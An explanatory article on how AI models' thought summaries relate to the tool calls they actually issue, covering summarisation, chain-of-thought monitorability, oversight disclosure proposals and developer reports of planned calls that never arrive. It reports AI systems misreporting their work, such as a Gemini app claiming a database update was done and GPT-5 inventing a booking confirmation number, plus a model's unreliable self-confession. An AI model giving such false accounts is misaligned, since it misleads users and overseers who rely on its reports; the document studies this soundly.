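# Model Thought Summaries as Evidence of Intended Actions, and Their Limits for Debugging

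## What thought summaries are and how a model issues a tool call

A thought summary is a condensed version of the reasoning that an AI model generates before it answers a question or takes an action. Companies that sell access to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often keep the reasoning private and show the summary instead. Software developers read these summaries when their program fails, because the summary in the log looks like an explanation.

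Google's *Gemini thinking*, the guide to the reasoning features of its Gemini models, advises developers to analyse thought summaries to understand failures. An older version says developers can see how the model "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". This is a stronger claim than saying the summaries are useful, and it may well be false even when they are useful.

Thought summaries are especially hard to use as evidence when they contain a sentence such as "I will call the weather function for Boston" and no call arrives. The summary may misreport the reasoning, the model may have generated the plan and then gone on to something else, or it may have generated the call and other software lost it. A reader with only the summary can't tell which happened.

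### From tokens to actions

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's input consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tokens generated so far. From this input, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the input, and the process repeats.

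A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate working before its answer. This working, called the raw reasoning or chain of thought, is ordinary text. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* (2026) compares it to a scratchpad that the model fills in as part of its response.

Write $q$ for the request, $r$ for the raw reasoning and $y$ for whatever the model generates after it. Then

$$p(r, y \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\; p(y \mid q, r).$$

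People expect thoughts to be informative about actions because the model generates $y$ with $r$ in its input, as the term $p(y \mid q, r)$ shows. But the formula doesn't specify how strongly $y$ depends on $r$. A model can generate output that doesn't match a plan in its input, just as it can fail to follow an instruction in its input.

After reasoning, the model may produce an answer or a tool call, which is a structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. The model cannot run the function itself. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* explains that the developer's program extracts the name and arguments, executes the function, and sends the result back to the model. A program that repeats this cycle to reach a goal is an agent.

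In the sample code in Schmid's *Getting started with the Gemini Interactions API*, the program runs any calls the model has returned, sends back the results, and repeats this cycle until a response contains no call. So if a model plans a call but doesn't issue it, a program like this one treats the task as finished and raises no error.

### One turn with a weather function

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Boston. The program sends the model this question and a declaration of the available function, `get_weather`. The declaration contains the function's name, a one-line description, and its only parameter, `location`.

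The model first generates raw reasoning. Google does not return this text, so its wording is unknown, but it might note that the question needs current data, that `get_weather` supplies such data, and that the function requires a place name. Google's *Interactions API* (2026), a guide to a change in the company's programming interface, gives a sample of the response the developer receives instead. It contains a thought summary, "I need to check the weather in Boston...", accompanied by an unreadable string of characters called the thought signature, and then a call to `get_weather` with the argument `"Boston, MA"`. The response's status is `requires_action`, meaning that the model has stopped and the program has to act. The program runs the function, gets back, say, 12 degrees and rain, and sends that to the model as a function response. The model then generates the final text for the user.

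In this example, the summary has "Boston" but the call has "Boston, MA". The summary doesn't show whether the model settled on Massachusetts in its raw reasoning or first added the state when it generated the argument. Google's guide also prints the same turn in the interface's earlier format, where the response consists of a signature and the identical call, with no summary.

The sentence about Boston is a stated plan, meaning a sentence in the thoughts stating that the model will take a particular action. The term describes text and implies nothing about inner experience. This stated plan is a loose one because it specifies neither the function nor the argument. A reader who takes it to mean "call `get_weather` with Boston, MA" has filled in both.

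Google's newer interface, the Interactions API, returns a list of steps, while the older one, `generateContent`, returns a list of parts. A thought part carries a `thought` flag and holds the summary, a `functionCall` part holds the tool call, and text parts hold the answer. In either interface, the thoughts may be blank. Google says this can happen when a simple request needs little reasoning, when the developer has switched summaries off, or when the reasoning takes the form of images.

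A turn can also contain several calls. Google's *Thought signatures* gives the example of a user who asks for the status of flight AA100 and for a taxi two hours before departure if the flight is delayed. The model calls `check_flight`, learns that the flight is delayed and leaves at 12 PM, and calls `book_taxi` with the time 10 AM. Before the first result came back, no thought could have contained that time, and the model could only have planned the taxi conditionally. If the flight had been on time, the model would have been correct not to call `book_taxi`, even after planning for it. Anyone who counts unfulfilled plans therefore has to check whether each plan was conditional.

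### Reasoning, calls and answers in one stream

Google's interface presents thoughts and calls as separate objects, so readers may assume that separate mechanisms produce them. OpenAI (2025) documents Harmony, a format that shows the text underlying the thoughts and calls of gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download and run.

In Harmony, the model generates everything as a single sequence of tokens, including special markers that open a message, close it, or assign it to one of three channels. The `analysis` channel holds the raw reasoning, the `commentary` channel normally holds calls to the developer's functions, and the `final` channel holds the answer for the user. In OpenAI's example about the weather in San Francisco, the model first generates a marker that opens the analysis channel, the sentence "Need to use function get_current_weather.", and a marker that ends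 the message. It then opens a message on the commentary channel, with a header that addresses it to `functions.get_current_weather` and marks the content as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. The content is `{"location":"San Francisco"}`. Finally, the model generates a marker meaning that the tool call is complete, and the software stops generating and hands over to the program.

The markers are ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary. Token 200012 completes a tool call, and token 200002 completes a final answer. Whether a call happens therefore depends on which tokens the model generates after its reasoning. Once the model has generated "Need to use function get_current_weather.", its training makes it likely to open a commentary message to that function. But the sequence would still be well formed if the model instead opened the final channel and told the user something about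 San Francisco.

In Harmony, a model may also state a plan outside its reasoning, by writing a short action plan on the commentary channel before a series of tool calls. OpenAI calls this a preamble and, unlike the raw reasoning, it is meant for the user. The model can fail to carry out a preamble, just as it can fail to carry out a plan in its thoughts, but the user sees the full preamble rather than a summary.

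The serving layer is the software between the model's tokens and the developer's program. It includes a parser, which reads the markers and sorts the text into reasoning, calls and answer, and it may also include a summariser. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI asks those who deploy the models not to show raw reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as its own products do. In those products, a separate summariser model also reviews the text and blocks harmful material, so a summary may both shorten and censor the raw reasoning. Google describes its summaries only as summarised versions of the raw thoughts.

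### What the model continues from

When a program returns the weather in Boston, the model has to continue from where it stopped. It works from something other than the summary that the developer sees in the log.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to put the raw reasoning back into the input along with the function's result as long as the model's latest message is a tool call, so that the model can continue from it. Once the model has given a final answer, developers are supposed to drop the earlier reasoning before the next turn. If a developer who is debugging asks the model one turn later why it never called the weather function, the model has to reconstruct an explanation from the visible conversation, because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the input.

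Gemini does the same job with thought signatures. The `generateContent` interface is stateless, meaning that the server treats each request as new and the program must resend the conversation every time. The signature travels with it. On the version of Google's *Thought signatures* for its cloud service, the company calls the signature an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process and compares it to a "save state" from which the model can resume after a tool result. For the Gemini 3 models, a request that lacks the required signature on a function call in the current turn fails with an error. (The official libraries attach signatures automatically, and the Interactions API can keep the whole history on Google's servers, so many developers never handle one.)

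Developers cannot read a signature, and it is not clear from outside what one contains. It could hold the full raw reasoning, a compressed form of it, or a pointer to a copy on a server. Google's reference entry for the same field in the newer interface describes it as "a signature hash for backend validation", which sounds more like a way to check data than to store it.

Tool calls imported from another model have no signatures, so a developer can insert a fixed dummy string to turn off the signature check. The model can then run without its earlier reasoning, but Google calls this a last resort and warns that it will make the model perform worse. The warning is a hint that the hidden state matters, though Google gives no figures to show how much.

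### The chain from computation to executed call

A model's internal computation produces raw reasoning and then a generated call, which is parsed and then executed. The summary is derived from the raw reasoning, but the call is not derived from the summary. A developer who reads a summary to explain an action is making inferences across all of these stages.

| Link | What the reader assumes | How it can fail |
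|---|---|---|
| Internal computation to raw reasoning | The text reflects what drove the output | Something the text never mentions drove it |
| Raw reasoning to summary | The summary keeps the plan and its arguments | The summariser drops, blurs or rewords them |
| Raw reasoning to generated call | The model generates the call it planned | It generates no call, or a call with other arguments |
| Generated call to parsed call | The serving layer recognises the call | The call is malformed, or the parser has a fault |
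| Parsed call to executed call | The program runs what it received | The program discards the call, or the function fails |

Two of these failures are omissions and parameter mismatches. An omission is a turn in which a stated plan to call a tool is not followed by a call. A parameter mismatch is a turn in which the right tool is called with arguments that differ from those in the plan. Both terms describe what the developer observes, without identifying which step failed. For example, an omission in the log could come from the model or from a parser that failed to recognise a valid call.

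The interface returns a finish reason, a code for why generation ended, which gives some help with the later links. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* defines about twenty. `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` means that the model generated a call with invalid syntax, which the software could not parse. `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` covers calls that make no sense in context, such as a call to a function the developer never declared. Either code shows that the model attempted a call. `MAX_TOKENS` means that the model reached its length limit. Reasoning counts towards that limit, so a model can reach it while still thinking and never issue the call.

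The least informative code is `STOP`, which means the model reached a natural stopping point. It applies equally to a model that had nothing left to do and to one that generated a plan to check the weather but ended its turn without checking it.

The developer has hardly any information about the earlier links. The response includes a count of thought tokens, because Google charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary. The count shows how much text the model generated, but not how much of its content the summary leaves out.

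### Predicting, causing and explaining

People who say that a model's thoughts can or can't be trusted often don't distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning text reflects what produced the output. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect or predict a given behaviour from that text.

Text can reliably predict a model's actions without explaining what caused them. For example, a model's internal computation might settle on calling `get_weather` before the model generates any reasoning, and the model might then always generate a sentence announcing the call. An observer could use that sentence to predict the calls perfectly, but it would not explain how the model made the decision. Conversely, a terse note may reflect exactly what drove the output but be too cryptic for anyone else to use. Monitorability also depends on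 what the observer can read, so the raw reasoning may be much more monitorable than the summary.

For a developer with a log full of stated plans, it helps to split the matter into three questions.

We can test whether the text predicts the action by taking many turns in which the thoughts contain a plan to call `get_weather` and counting how often the model makes the call, and how often it uses the planned arguments. The summary is enough for this, without any knowledge of the model's internals.

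To test whether the raw reasoning causes the action, an experimenter has to change the reasoning, because counting cannot rule out a common cause of both the plan and the call. For example, the experimenter could change "Boston" to "Denver" in the raw reasoning, let the model continue, and check which city appears in the call. In the notation above, this means replacing $r$ with another text $r'$ and comparing $p(y \mid q, r)$ with $p(y \mid q, r')$. Editing the summary would not test this, because the model did not generate the call from the summary.

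A plan in a model's thoughts can affect what the model does even when the justification next to it has no effect. For example, Google's guide to function calling in the older Gemini interface describes a mode, `ANY`, that forces the model to call a function instead of replying in text. Suppose a developer turns this mode on, the thoughts contain "The user wants current conditions, so I need to check the weather," and the model then makes the predicted call. The raw reasoning may have determined which function the model called and for which city. But the model made a call because of the setting, and it would have called some function even if the user had only said hello.

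## What a summary leaves out of the raw reasoning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't give developers readable raw reasoning from the models they host. Developers get either a summary or nothing. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason, while Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current guide to Claude's reasoning features, mentions preventing misuse. The companies also have a commercial reason, because competitors could train their own models on the text, as Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

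| Company | Who writes the summary | What the developer gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google doesn't say | No summary |
| OpenAI | A separate summariser model | No summary |
| Anthropic | A different model from the one the developer called | On Claude Opus 4.7 and most later models, an empty field; on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models, a summary |

None of the three companies names its summariser. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that some developers have to verify their organisation before switching summaries on. OpenAI doesn't offer raw reasoning with its hosted models, so anyone who wants it from OpenAI has to run gpt-oss.

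Google used to show Gemini's raw thoughts in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but replaced them with summaries in 2025. Developers complained at length in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, where a Google employee conceded that the summaries lacked the depth and nuance developers needed to debug prompts. Google still recommends reading the summaries for roughly that purpose.

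Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, also replied in *Massive Regression*. He called the summary "purely cosmetic" because Google produces it after the fact and the model still reasons with its full thoughts. He meant to reassure people who thought summaries had made Gemini worse.

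### What changed at Anthropic

Accounts of Anthropic's policy on showing reasoning contradict each other, partly because the policy changed and partly because Anthropic described it in two ways. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. Anthropic (2025) then wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing, that a smaller model would summarise long reasoning, but that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need this. The software developer Simon Willison had been frustrated to hear that Claude 4 hid some of its reasoning. He quoted the passage and concluded that "mostly you get the whole thing".

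Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the programmers' guide of the same period, described the output of Claude 4 models simply as summarised, with the first few lines more verbose. Both statements might be true if a short thought process fitted entirely within those lines. But a developer couldn't have known from the text alone whether a log was raw.

Outsiders were confused about whether Anthropic showed Claude's raw reasoning. In June 2025, the blog post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* credited Anthropic with showing the full text. Later, in an online discussion titled *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, participants noticed that Anthropic had repeated its claim that summaries were rare for Sonnet 4.5, then dropped it from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and they disagreed about why. One participant guessed that Claude's displayed reasoning was usually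 raw, partly because it felt so natural.

Anthropic's guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, now describes the displayed text as "never the raw chain of thought", and no setting returns the raw version. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer if asked. The 5% figure is therefore obsolete, and citing it for a current model overstates what the log contains.

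Some of the text in a Claude log doesn't come from the reasoning. Several recent models can write a progress update before a tool call, a note that tells the person watching what the model has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's sample, the update ends "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call", and a call to `edit_file` follows. The developer receives a summary of this note and, on the `summarized` setting, can't distinguish it from a summary of reasoning. A plan stated in such a log may therefore be something the model wrote for the person watching.

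### A dropped plan that survives in the summary

Few people outside the AI companies have been able to compare a summary with the raw reasoning. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the reasoning they examined from commercial models was more detailed than the companies' summaries, though they could not guarantee that it exactly matched the models' private reasoning. The companies' guides give no figures for what their summaries keep or get wrong. In its guide, Anthropic says only that summarisation preserves the "key ideas".

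Suitable measures do exist. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) defines some for a different kind of summary, one from which a model continues a long problem without the full text of its earlier reasoning. Let $H$ be the raw reasoning, $S$ the summary, and $I(X)$ the set of items, such as numbers or moves in a puzzle, that fixed rules extract from a text $X$. Then

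$$\text{Recall}(S,H) = \frac{|I(H) \cap I(S)|}{|I(H)|}, \qquad \text{Bad}(S,H) = \frac{|I_{\text{bad}}(S;H)|}{|I(S)|},$$

where $I_{\text{bad}}$ contains the summary's items that are absent from the raw reasoning or conflict with it. A summary can score well on one measure and badly on the other. A single correct sentence has a bad-item rate of zero and very low recall.

Here is an invented example. A user pastes tonight's forecast for Boston into the conversation and asks whether to take an umbrella. The model generates this raw reasoning:

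> The user wants to know whether to take an umbrella in Boston tonight. I could call get_weather for Boston. But wait, that only returns current conditions, and the user already pasted tonight's forecast, which shows rain from 7 PM. I'll answer from the forecast instead of making the call.

The summariser turns it into this:

> The user is asking about tonight's weather in Boston. I'll call the weather function to check.

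The raw reasoning contains about six items: the question about tonight, the possible call, the function's limitation, the pasted forecast, the decision against calling, and the plan to answer from the forecast. The summary keeps the question and the call, so its recall is 2/6. Its bad-item rate depends on the extraction rules. If the rules cover only whether the text mentions a call to `get_weather`, both items match the source and the rate is 0. If they also cover whether the model kept or dropped the plan to call it, the call conflicts with the source and the rate is 1/2. Plans are harder to check this way than numbers or puzzle moves, because a withdrawn plan is easy to miscount as a current one.

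In the log, this turn appears as an omission with a finish reason of `STOP`, but the model was right not to call the function. A developer who trusts the summary might add an instruction to call `get_weather` for every question about weather. The model would then fetch the current conditions, which don't help with a question about tonight.

Streaming could make this kind of error more likely, because Google returns incremental summaries while the model is still generating. A sentence about the planned call might therefore reach the log before the model has generated its objection. A later summary could correct the impression, but only if it includes the objection, which the summariser might omit because "so no call" is only three words in a long text.

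Summaries don't always remove hesitation. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" runs to more than 70 words and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of Paris's charm, followed by a resolution to be brief. The model's answer is "The capital of France is Paris." Readers can't tell from the sample whether the model generated something about charm and then dropped it, or the summariser padded out a much shorter note.

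### Missing thoughts

Sometimes the summary doesn't arrive. In *Model thoughts stopped showing when using function calling*, another thread on Google's forum, a developer using a preview of Gemini 3 Flash reported that responses had contained both a thought part and a `functionCall` part until the previous day. The call and its thought signature still arrived, but the thought text was missing. Another developer had the same problem with plain text requests, even though the response still reported a count of thought tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned thoughts as usual with the same settings. One post announced a fix, but a developer in another post still saw the problem in about 30% of requests.

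A developer using Gemini 3 Pro reported in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that summaries had disappeared from ordinary requests but still appeared in streamed ones. This suggests that the serving layer was the cause, because streaming a response shouldn't affect whether the model reasons.

OpenAI's models have had similar gaps. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer who had asked o3, an older reasoning model, for a detailed summary posted a response containing a function call and an empty summary. Someone replied that this behaviour was known and expected under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. They suggested leaving the tools out, which doesn't help someone trying to find out why a tool call went wrong.

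Safety systems also remove text. Anthropic's API may return a redacted block, which contains only encrypted reasoning. Anthropic says the thinking displayed in the Claude app can stop partway, with a notice that the rest is unavailable.

A missing thought is not evidence that the model didn't reason. The reasoning token count is a better guide, since Google and OpenAI report it even when the developer sees no thoughts. With Claude, an empty thinking block generally means the model reasoned and Anthropic withheld the text. If the model skips reasoning for a simple request, the response contains no thinking block.

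Missing summaries can also distort the measured rate of unfulfilled plans. Suppose that in 100 turns the raw reasoning contains a plan to call a tool, and the model makes the call in 90 of them. The true omission rate is 10%. If summaries are missing from half of the turns with a call and none of the turns without one, a researcher working from the remaining summaries would find 55 plans and 10 omissions, a rate of 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the losses are this uneven. But the Gemini 3 Flash report describes calls arriving without their thoughts, and that kind of loss would inflate the rate.

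### What researchers ask developers to disclose

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* said in 2025 that no tools existed for checking a summary against the full reasoning. It argued for graded access, in which businesses that use models in critical applications would see the full reasoning, and safety researchers and regulators would get enough data to do their own checks.

Davies and Bearman have a more detailed proposal. They want AI companies to give qualified third parties, such as accredited researchers and governments, access to raw reasoning and to relevant details of each model's architecture. They also want companies to publish four kinds of results:

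- how easily a person can follow the raw reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model scores on several tests of faithfulness
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the company's monitoring system
- how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

An October 2026 audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rated all three companies' disclosure as full on the last of these and partial on everything else, including access. Access is feasible at least on a small scale, since several developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment of risks.

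These results would all describe the raw reasoning, so a developer who sees only summaries would still not know how much the summaries distort it. A third party with access to both could measure the distortion and publish the recall and bad-item rates without publishing any reasoning. This seems likely to add little work to the proposal, and it would avoid most of the companies' objections to releasing the text.

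*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) would require anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning to state the property in question, their level of access, the text they examined and the chain of evidence behind the claim. In the umbrella example, a developer who reported that the model had planned a call and forgotten to make it would also have to say that they had read only a summary.

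### Reasoning outside the text

The developer in the umbrella example would see at once from the raw reasoning why there was no call, though for some newer models even the raw reasoning may not be enough.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the system card, which Davies and Bearman quote, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Press reports attributed this to a "looped transformer", though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses one.

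An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, computes each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, while a looped transformer uses some of the same layers repeatedly. If a stack of $L$ layers runs $k$ times, the model can perform roughly $kL$ steps in sequence before it generates the next token, and none of those steps appears as text. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning.

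Astra still generates a chain of thought, and a model that can reason without text doesn't necessarily do so on every turn. The trend also isn't the same everywhere. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, but said its reasoning was legible and informative.

Still, a model with more hidden computation could generate "I could call get_weather for Boston", determine before the next token that the call was pointless, and go straight to the answer. The raw reasoning would then contain the plan but not the reason for dropping it, and even the most accurate summariser could not recover that reason.

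## Reports of tool calls planned in thoughts but never issued

In the umbrella example, the model was right not to make the call. Developers have also reported many cases in which the task plainly needed a call and the model's output included a plan to make one, but no call arrived. The plan was sometimes in the thoughts and sometimes in the visible answer. Most of these reports are posts on company support forums, and the developers usually saw only what the API or a coding tool returned to them.

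### An announced call and an empty response

A developer started the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro ending the turn when it tries calling a tool* on Google's forum. The developer was using Vercel's AI SDK, a library that connects programs to models from different companies, and had given the model several tools. The `command` tool worked consistently, but when the model should have called `code`, which ran code in a sandbox, the response stopped with no call and no error.

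Only one person in the thread describes the thoughts. This developer had switched them on and had the problem with the whole Gemini 2.5 series: "it says it will use the tool but no tools are eventually called". The API then returned an empty string with the finish reason `STOP`. The post doesn't quote the thoughts, so it's unclear whether they named a tool or gave arguments. The developer was also using Vercel's library and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and wondered whether to ask Vercel instead.

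Vercel's library can't explain every case, because another developer in the thread had calls go missing at random while running Google's own sample code. A third developer's customised versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were supposed to fetch data and then call `display_chart`, but they made the second call only about half the time and otherwise returned an empty string. That is the only failure rate in the thread, and it comes from one company's charting feature. A Google employee building a coding agent as a side project found that chains of calls typically ended after the first one, though the agent worked well with Claude.

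Google's support staff replied that this "definitely seems to be a bug" and asked for logs by private message, but two of the developers couldn't work out how to send them. No diagnosis followed in the thread.

The most useful clue is the original post's report that Gemini could call `code` consistently if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already called it in the conversation, and most of the time if Gemini had called `command` first. This suggests that the fault lay in what the model generated, because an earlier call gives the model an example to follow but shouldn't affect a parser. But the example might also have led the model to use a format that the parser could read, so a parser fault is still possible.

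A conversation's history can also make a model stop. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that Claude sometimes returns an empty response after a tool result, with the code `end_turn`, its counterpart to `STOP`. This can happen when developers add a line of text after every tool result, because the history then shows the user speaking after each result and Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. Nobody has shown that this explains the Gemini failures, though a developer could easily check for it.

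Some failures are intermittent even when the history doesn't change. A developer reported in *Intermittent "STOP" without tool_calls in gemini-2.5-flash using LangChain* that the same query and instructions sometimes worked and sometimes produced `STOP` with zero output tokens. Random token sampling or an unreliable server could cause this.

### Arguments that appear in the thoughts but not in the call

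*Incident Report*, a post about Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, describes a different failure. During a long migration task, the agent's thoughts reportedly listed every required argument, but the call that followed omitted some or all of them. In one example, the agent called `run_shell_command` with an empty object, `{}`, instead of a command. The software rejected the call and returned an error naming the missing argument. The agent acknowledged the mistake, planned a correction, and then issued the same call again.

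This is a parameter mismatch rather than an omission, because a call did arrive. It is easier to notice than a silent `STOP`, since every attempt leaves an error in the log. If the report is accurate, the thoughts were a good guide to what the call should have contained but not to what it actually contained, even after the model received the error.

The post attributes the missing calls to a disconnect between a "Reasoning Layer" and an "Output Layer". This seems inconsistent with how language models generally work, since in formats like Harmony the same network generates the reasoning and the call in a single stream. The agent may also have written the post itself. The post mostly refers to "the agent", but the phrase "Even when I implement a mandatory 'Pre-flight Checklist'" reads like the agent describing its own thoughts. An agent could accurately copy its earlier error messages into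 a report, but it has no special access to what caused the failure. The post doesn't name the model or include a transcript, and Google did not reply in the thread.

Armin Ronacher, a programmer, investigated a related failure much more thoroughly in the blog post *Better Models* (2026). Users of Pi, a coding agent, had found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to its file edits. Pi rejected these calls, but in the ones Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, so the model had written the right edit in an invalid format.

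A fresh request to edit a file didn't reproduce the problem, so Ronacher continued another user's long session, in which Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the thinking blocks from the history halved the failure rate, and switching on Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the failures in his runs. Strict mode appears to stop the model from generating any field that the tool's definition doesn't allow. If so, the extra fields came from the model, not from software that processed its output.

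Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained its newer models with software like its own coding agent, Claude Code, which silently discards unexpected fields, so the models never learned to avoid them. His evidence that the model generated the fields is much stronger, because he repeatedly reran a transcript, changing one thing at a time. The Gemini CLI report includes no transcript and no such tests.

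### Agents that announce a step and stop

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on models from several companies. In *[Bug] Gemini model stops after “generating...” when invoking MCP tool*, a developer using an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the agent would announce a tool call, display "generating…", and then do nothing. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting tools to models. Cursor's log had a line about creating initial data for each successful call but not for the failed ones, so the failed calls were lost somewhere between the announcement and Cursor's handling of them.

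The same Gemini model called the tool properly in Cline, another coding agent, and other models called it properly in Cursor. Cursor's staff opened a ticket and later said that version 0.50 had fixed the problem. The developer upgraded to 0.51 and still saw the problem, but only in long conversations and only with certain tools. One of these, `split_tasks`, took a list of tasks, each containing further lists. When the developer changed the tool to accept the whole list as a single string, the calls started working.

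Several of these reports involve complicated arguments. Pi's edit tool also uses a nested list, and a developer in the Gemini 2.5 thread noticed more failures with larger tool definitions. Passing everything as a string doesn't always fix the problem. In *Gemini 3 Pro unable to call MCP tools*, the model found the right tool for looking up a GitHub username, which already took some of its arguments as a string, but it looped in its thoughts and never called the tool.

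Cursor's staff gave a different explanation in *Gemini-2.5 pro model chat stopped with no reason*, where users described agents that stopped after writing that they would continue a fix. The staff said the issue was on Google's end and that they were working with Google on it. But users in the same thread reported the same problem with GPT-5. In *Agent mode stops on o3 and gemini-pro-2.5*, a user reported that the agent stopped with both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the same prompt. The example in that post ends with the agent writing that it will start with the tasks directory. If OpenAI's models also stop in Cursor, and Gemini also fails outside it, then neither Google's model nor Cursor alone can explain all the reports.

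Two reports about GLM 5.2 in Cursor show that users may not be able to tell from the screen whether the model generated a tool call. In *GLM 5.2 (high / max) does not invoke Cursor IDE tools*, a user had to nudge the model repeatedly before it would use any tool. The user suggested that the model might never generate a call, or that it might generate one that Cursor failed to parse. In *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, the model printed some planning text and then a complete request to read `/tmp/up-dp/01_table.json`. Cursor displayed the request as ordinary chat, markup included, and did not run it. If Cursor had hidden the markup, this user would also have seen a plan with no call.

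### Claude and GPT

Anthropic acknowledges the pattern in its own documentation, which is better evidence than a forum post because the company can test its models at scale. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that, deep into a long session, the model can occasionally end its turn with a sentence such as "I'll now run X" but no corresponding tool call. Replying "continue" is enough to restart it. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says much the same of that model on complex tasks. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to current models, lists finishing long tasks among the topics for Fable 5.2, and early stopping for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Anthropic calls the cases rare for Fable 5 but gives no rate for any of these models.

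Anthropic's main remedy for Fable 5.1 is an instruction to check the last paragraph before ending the turn and, if it contains a plan or a promise, to do that work immediately. The instruction opens with a statement that the model is operating autonomously and the user isn't watching, which Anthropic says accounts for much of the effect. So at least some of these stops may occur because the model has learned to work alongside people, and announces its next step to give them a chance to object even when nobody is there. In those cases no tool call has been lost, and an engineer looking for a parser fault won't find one.

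OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tells developers moving to Codex coding models to remove any instruction to write an upfront plan or status updates, because these can make the model stop before the work is complete. Models from GPT-5.3-Codex on handle intermediate messages better. OpenAI's standard prompt for the agent also has a "promise discipline" rule against committing to tests or large rewrites unless the model will do them now.

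Claude can also write a tool call into its answer as text instead of issuing it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says this occasionally happens when thinking is switched off. The turn ends normally, but the call never runs, and the stray text stays in the history and affects later turns. Anthropic's first recommendation is to keep thinking on, which means that the absence of thoughts can cause missing calls too.

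Developers had similar trouble when OpenAI released GPT-5. In the thread *GPT-5 Breaks the Agents SDK and Tool Calling*, one developer said that a request for Tesla's share price worked with GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 replied "I'll fetch you the price of TSLA!" and never called the tool. GPT-5 also called tools with wrong parameters, though less often. According to a later post in the thread, the problems were gone by GPT-5.2.

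The pattern also occurs in models that people run themselves. In *Model doesn't call tools*, the user infinitebibliography described a compressed model that answered a request about a file with "Sure, I will read the file" and then ended its turn. It could call tools only in long conversations that already contained calls, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered after an earlier call. In Cursor, however, Gemini worked in new chats and failed in long ones. These observations could both be true if earlier successful calls help and length itself hurts, but none of these reports separates the two effects.

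### A claim of success

*Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration* describes a developer's app that let the model run commands on a Windows computer. When asked to open the calculator, the model produced the thought "I will use the shell to open the calculator", the app logged the call, and the calculator opened. With more complicated commands, such as database updates, the model planned the call in its thoughts, but the app logged no call. The model then told the user it had done the job.

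This is more harmful than an empty response because the user has no reason to check. A developer in the GPT-5 thread had a similar case, where the model failed to call a ground transport app's booking function and invented a confirmation number. In both cases, comparing the answer with the call log exposes the false claim without the thoughts. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to make that comparison before reporting progress, and says this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests.

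The developer said the model was Gemini 1.5. Google replied that it no longer supported that model and asked whether the problem also occurred with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the thread contains no answer. Gemini 1.5 came out before Google's reasoning models, so the developer may have named the wrong model, or the "thinking" may have been ordinary text that the app labelled as thinking. The post calls the missing item a `tool_use` block, which is Anthropic's term, not Google's.

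The developer asked Google to guarantee that a response contains a call whenever the thoughts contain a plan to make one. This guarantee would prevent the failure but would also force a pointless call in the umbrella example.

### The model's explanation of its own failure

After the developer spent several rounds showing the model logs that lacked the commands, the model generated a confession that began "You've diagnosed it perfectly." It described a gap between thought and action in which the model composed the right command, then hallucinated the result without issuing the call. The developer took this as proof that the model was aware of the failure and couldn't override it.

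The model's confession proves very little. By then the conversation contained the logs and the developer's complaints, so the model could have written the confession from those alone. The confession also includes the line "I have a blind spot where I can't perceive that failure", but a model that couldn't perceive the failure couldn't report its cause. A developer could test such a confession by showing the model a doctored log, with a call removed that the model had made. If the model confessed just as fluently, the confession would be worthless as a diagnosis.

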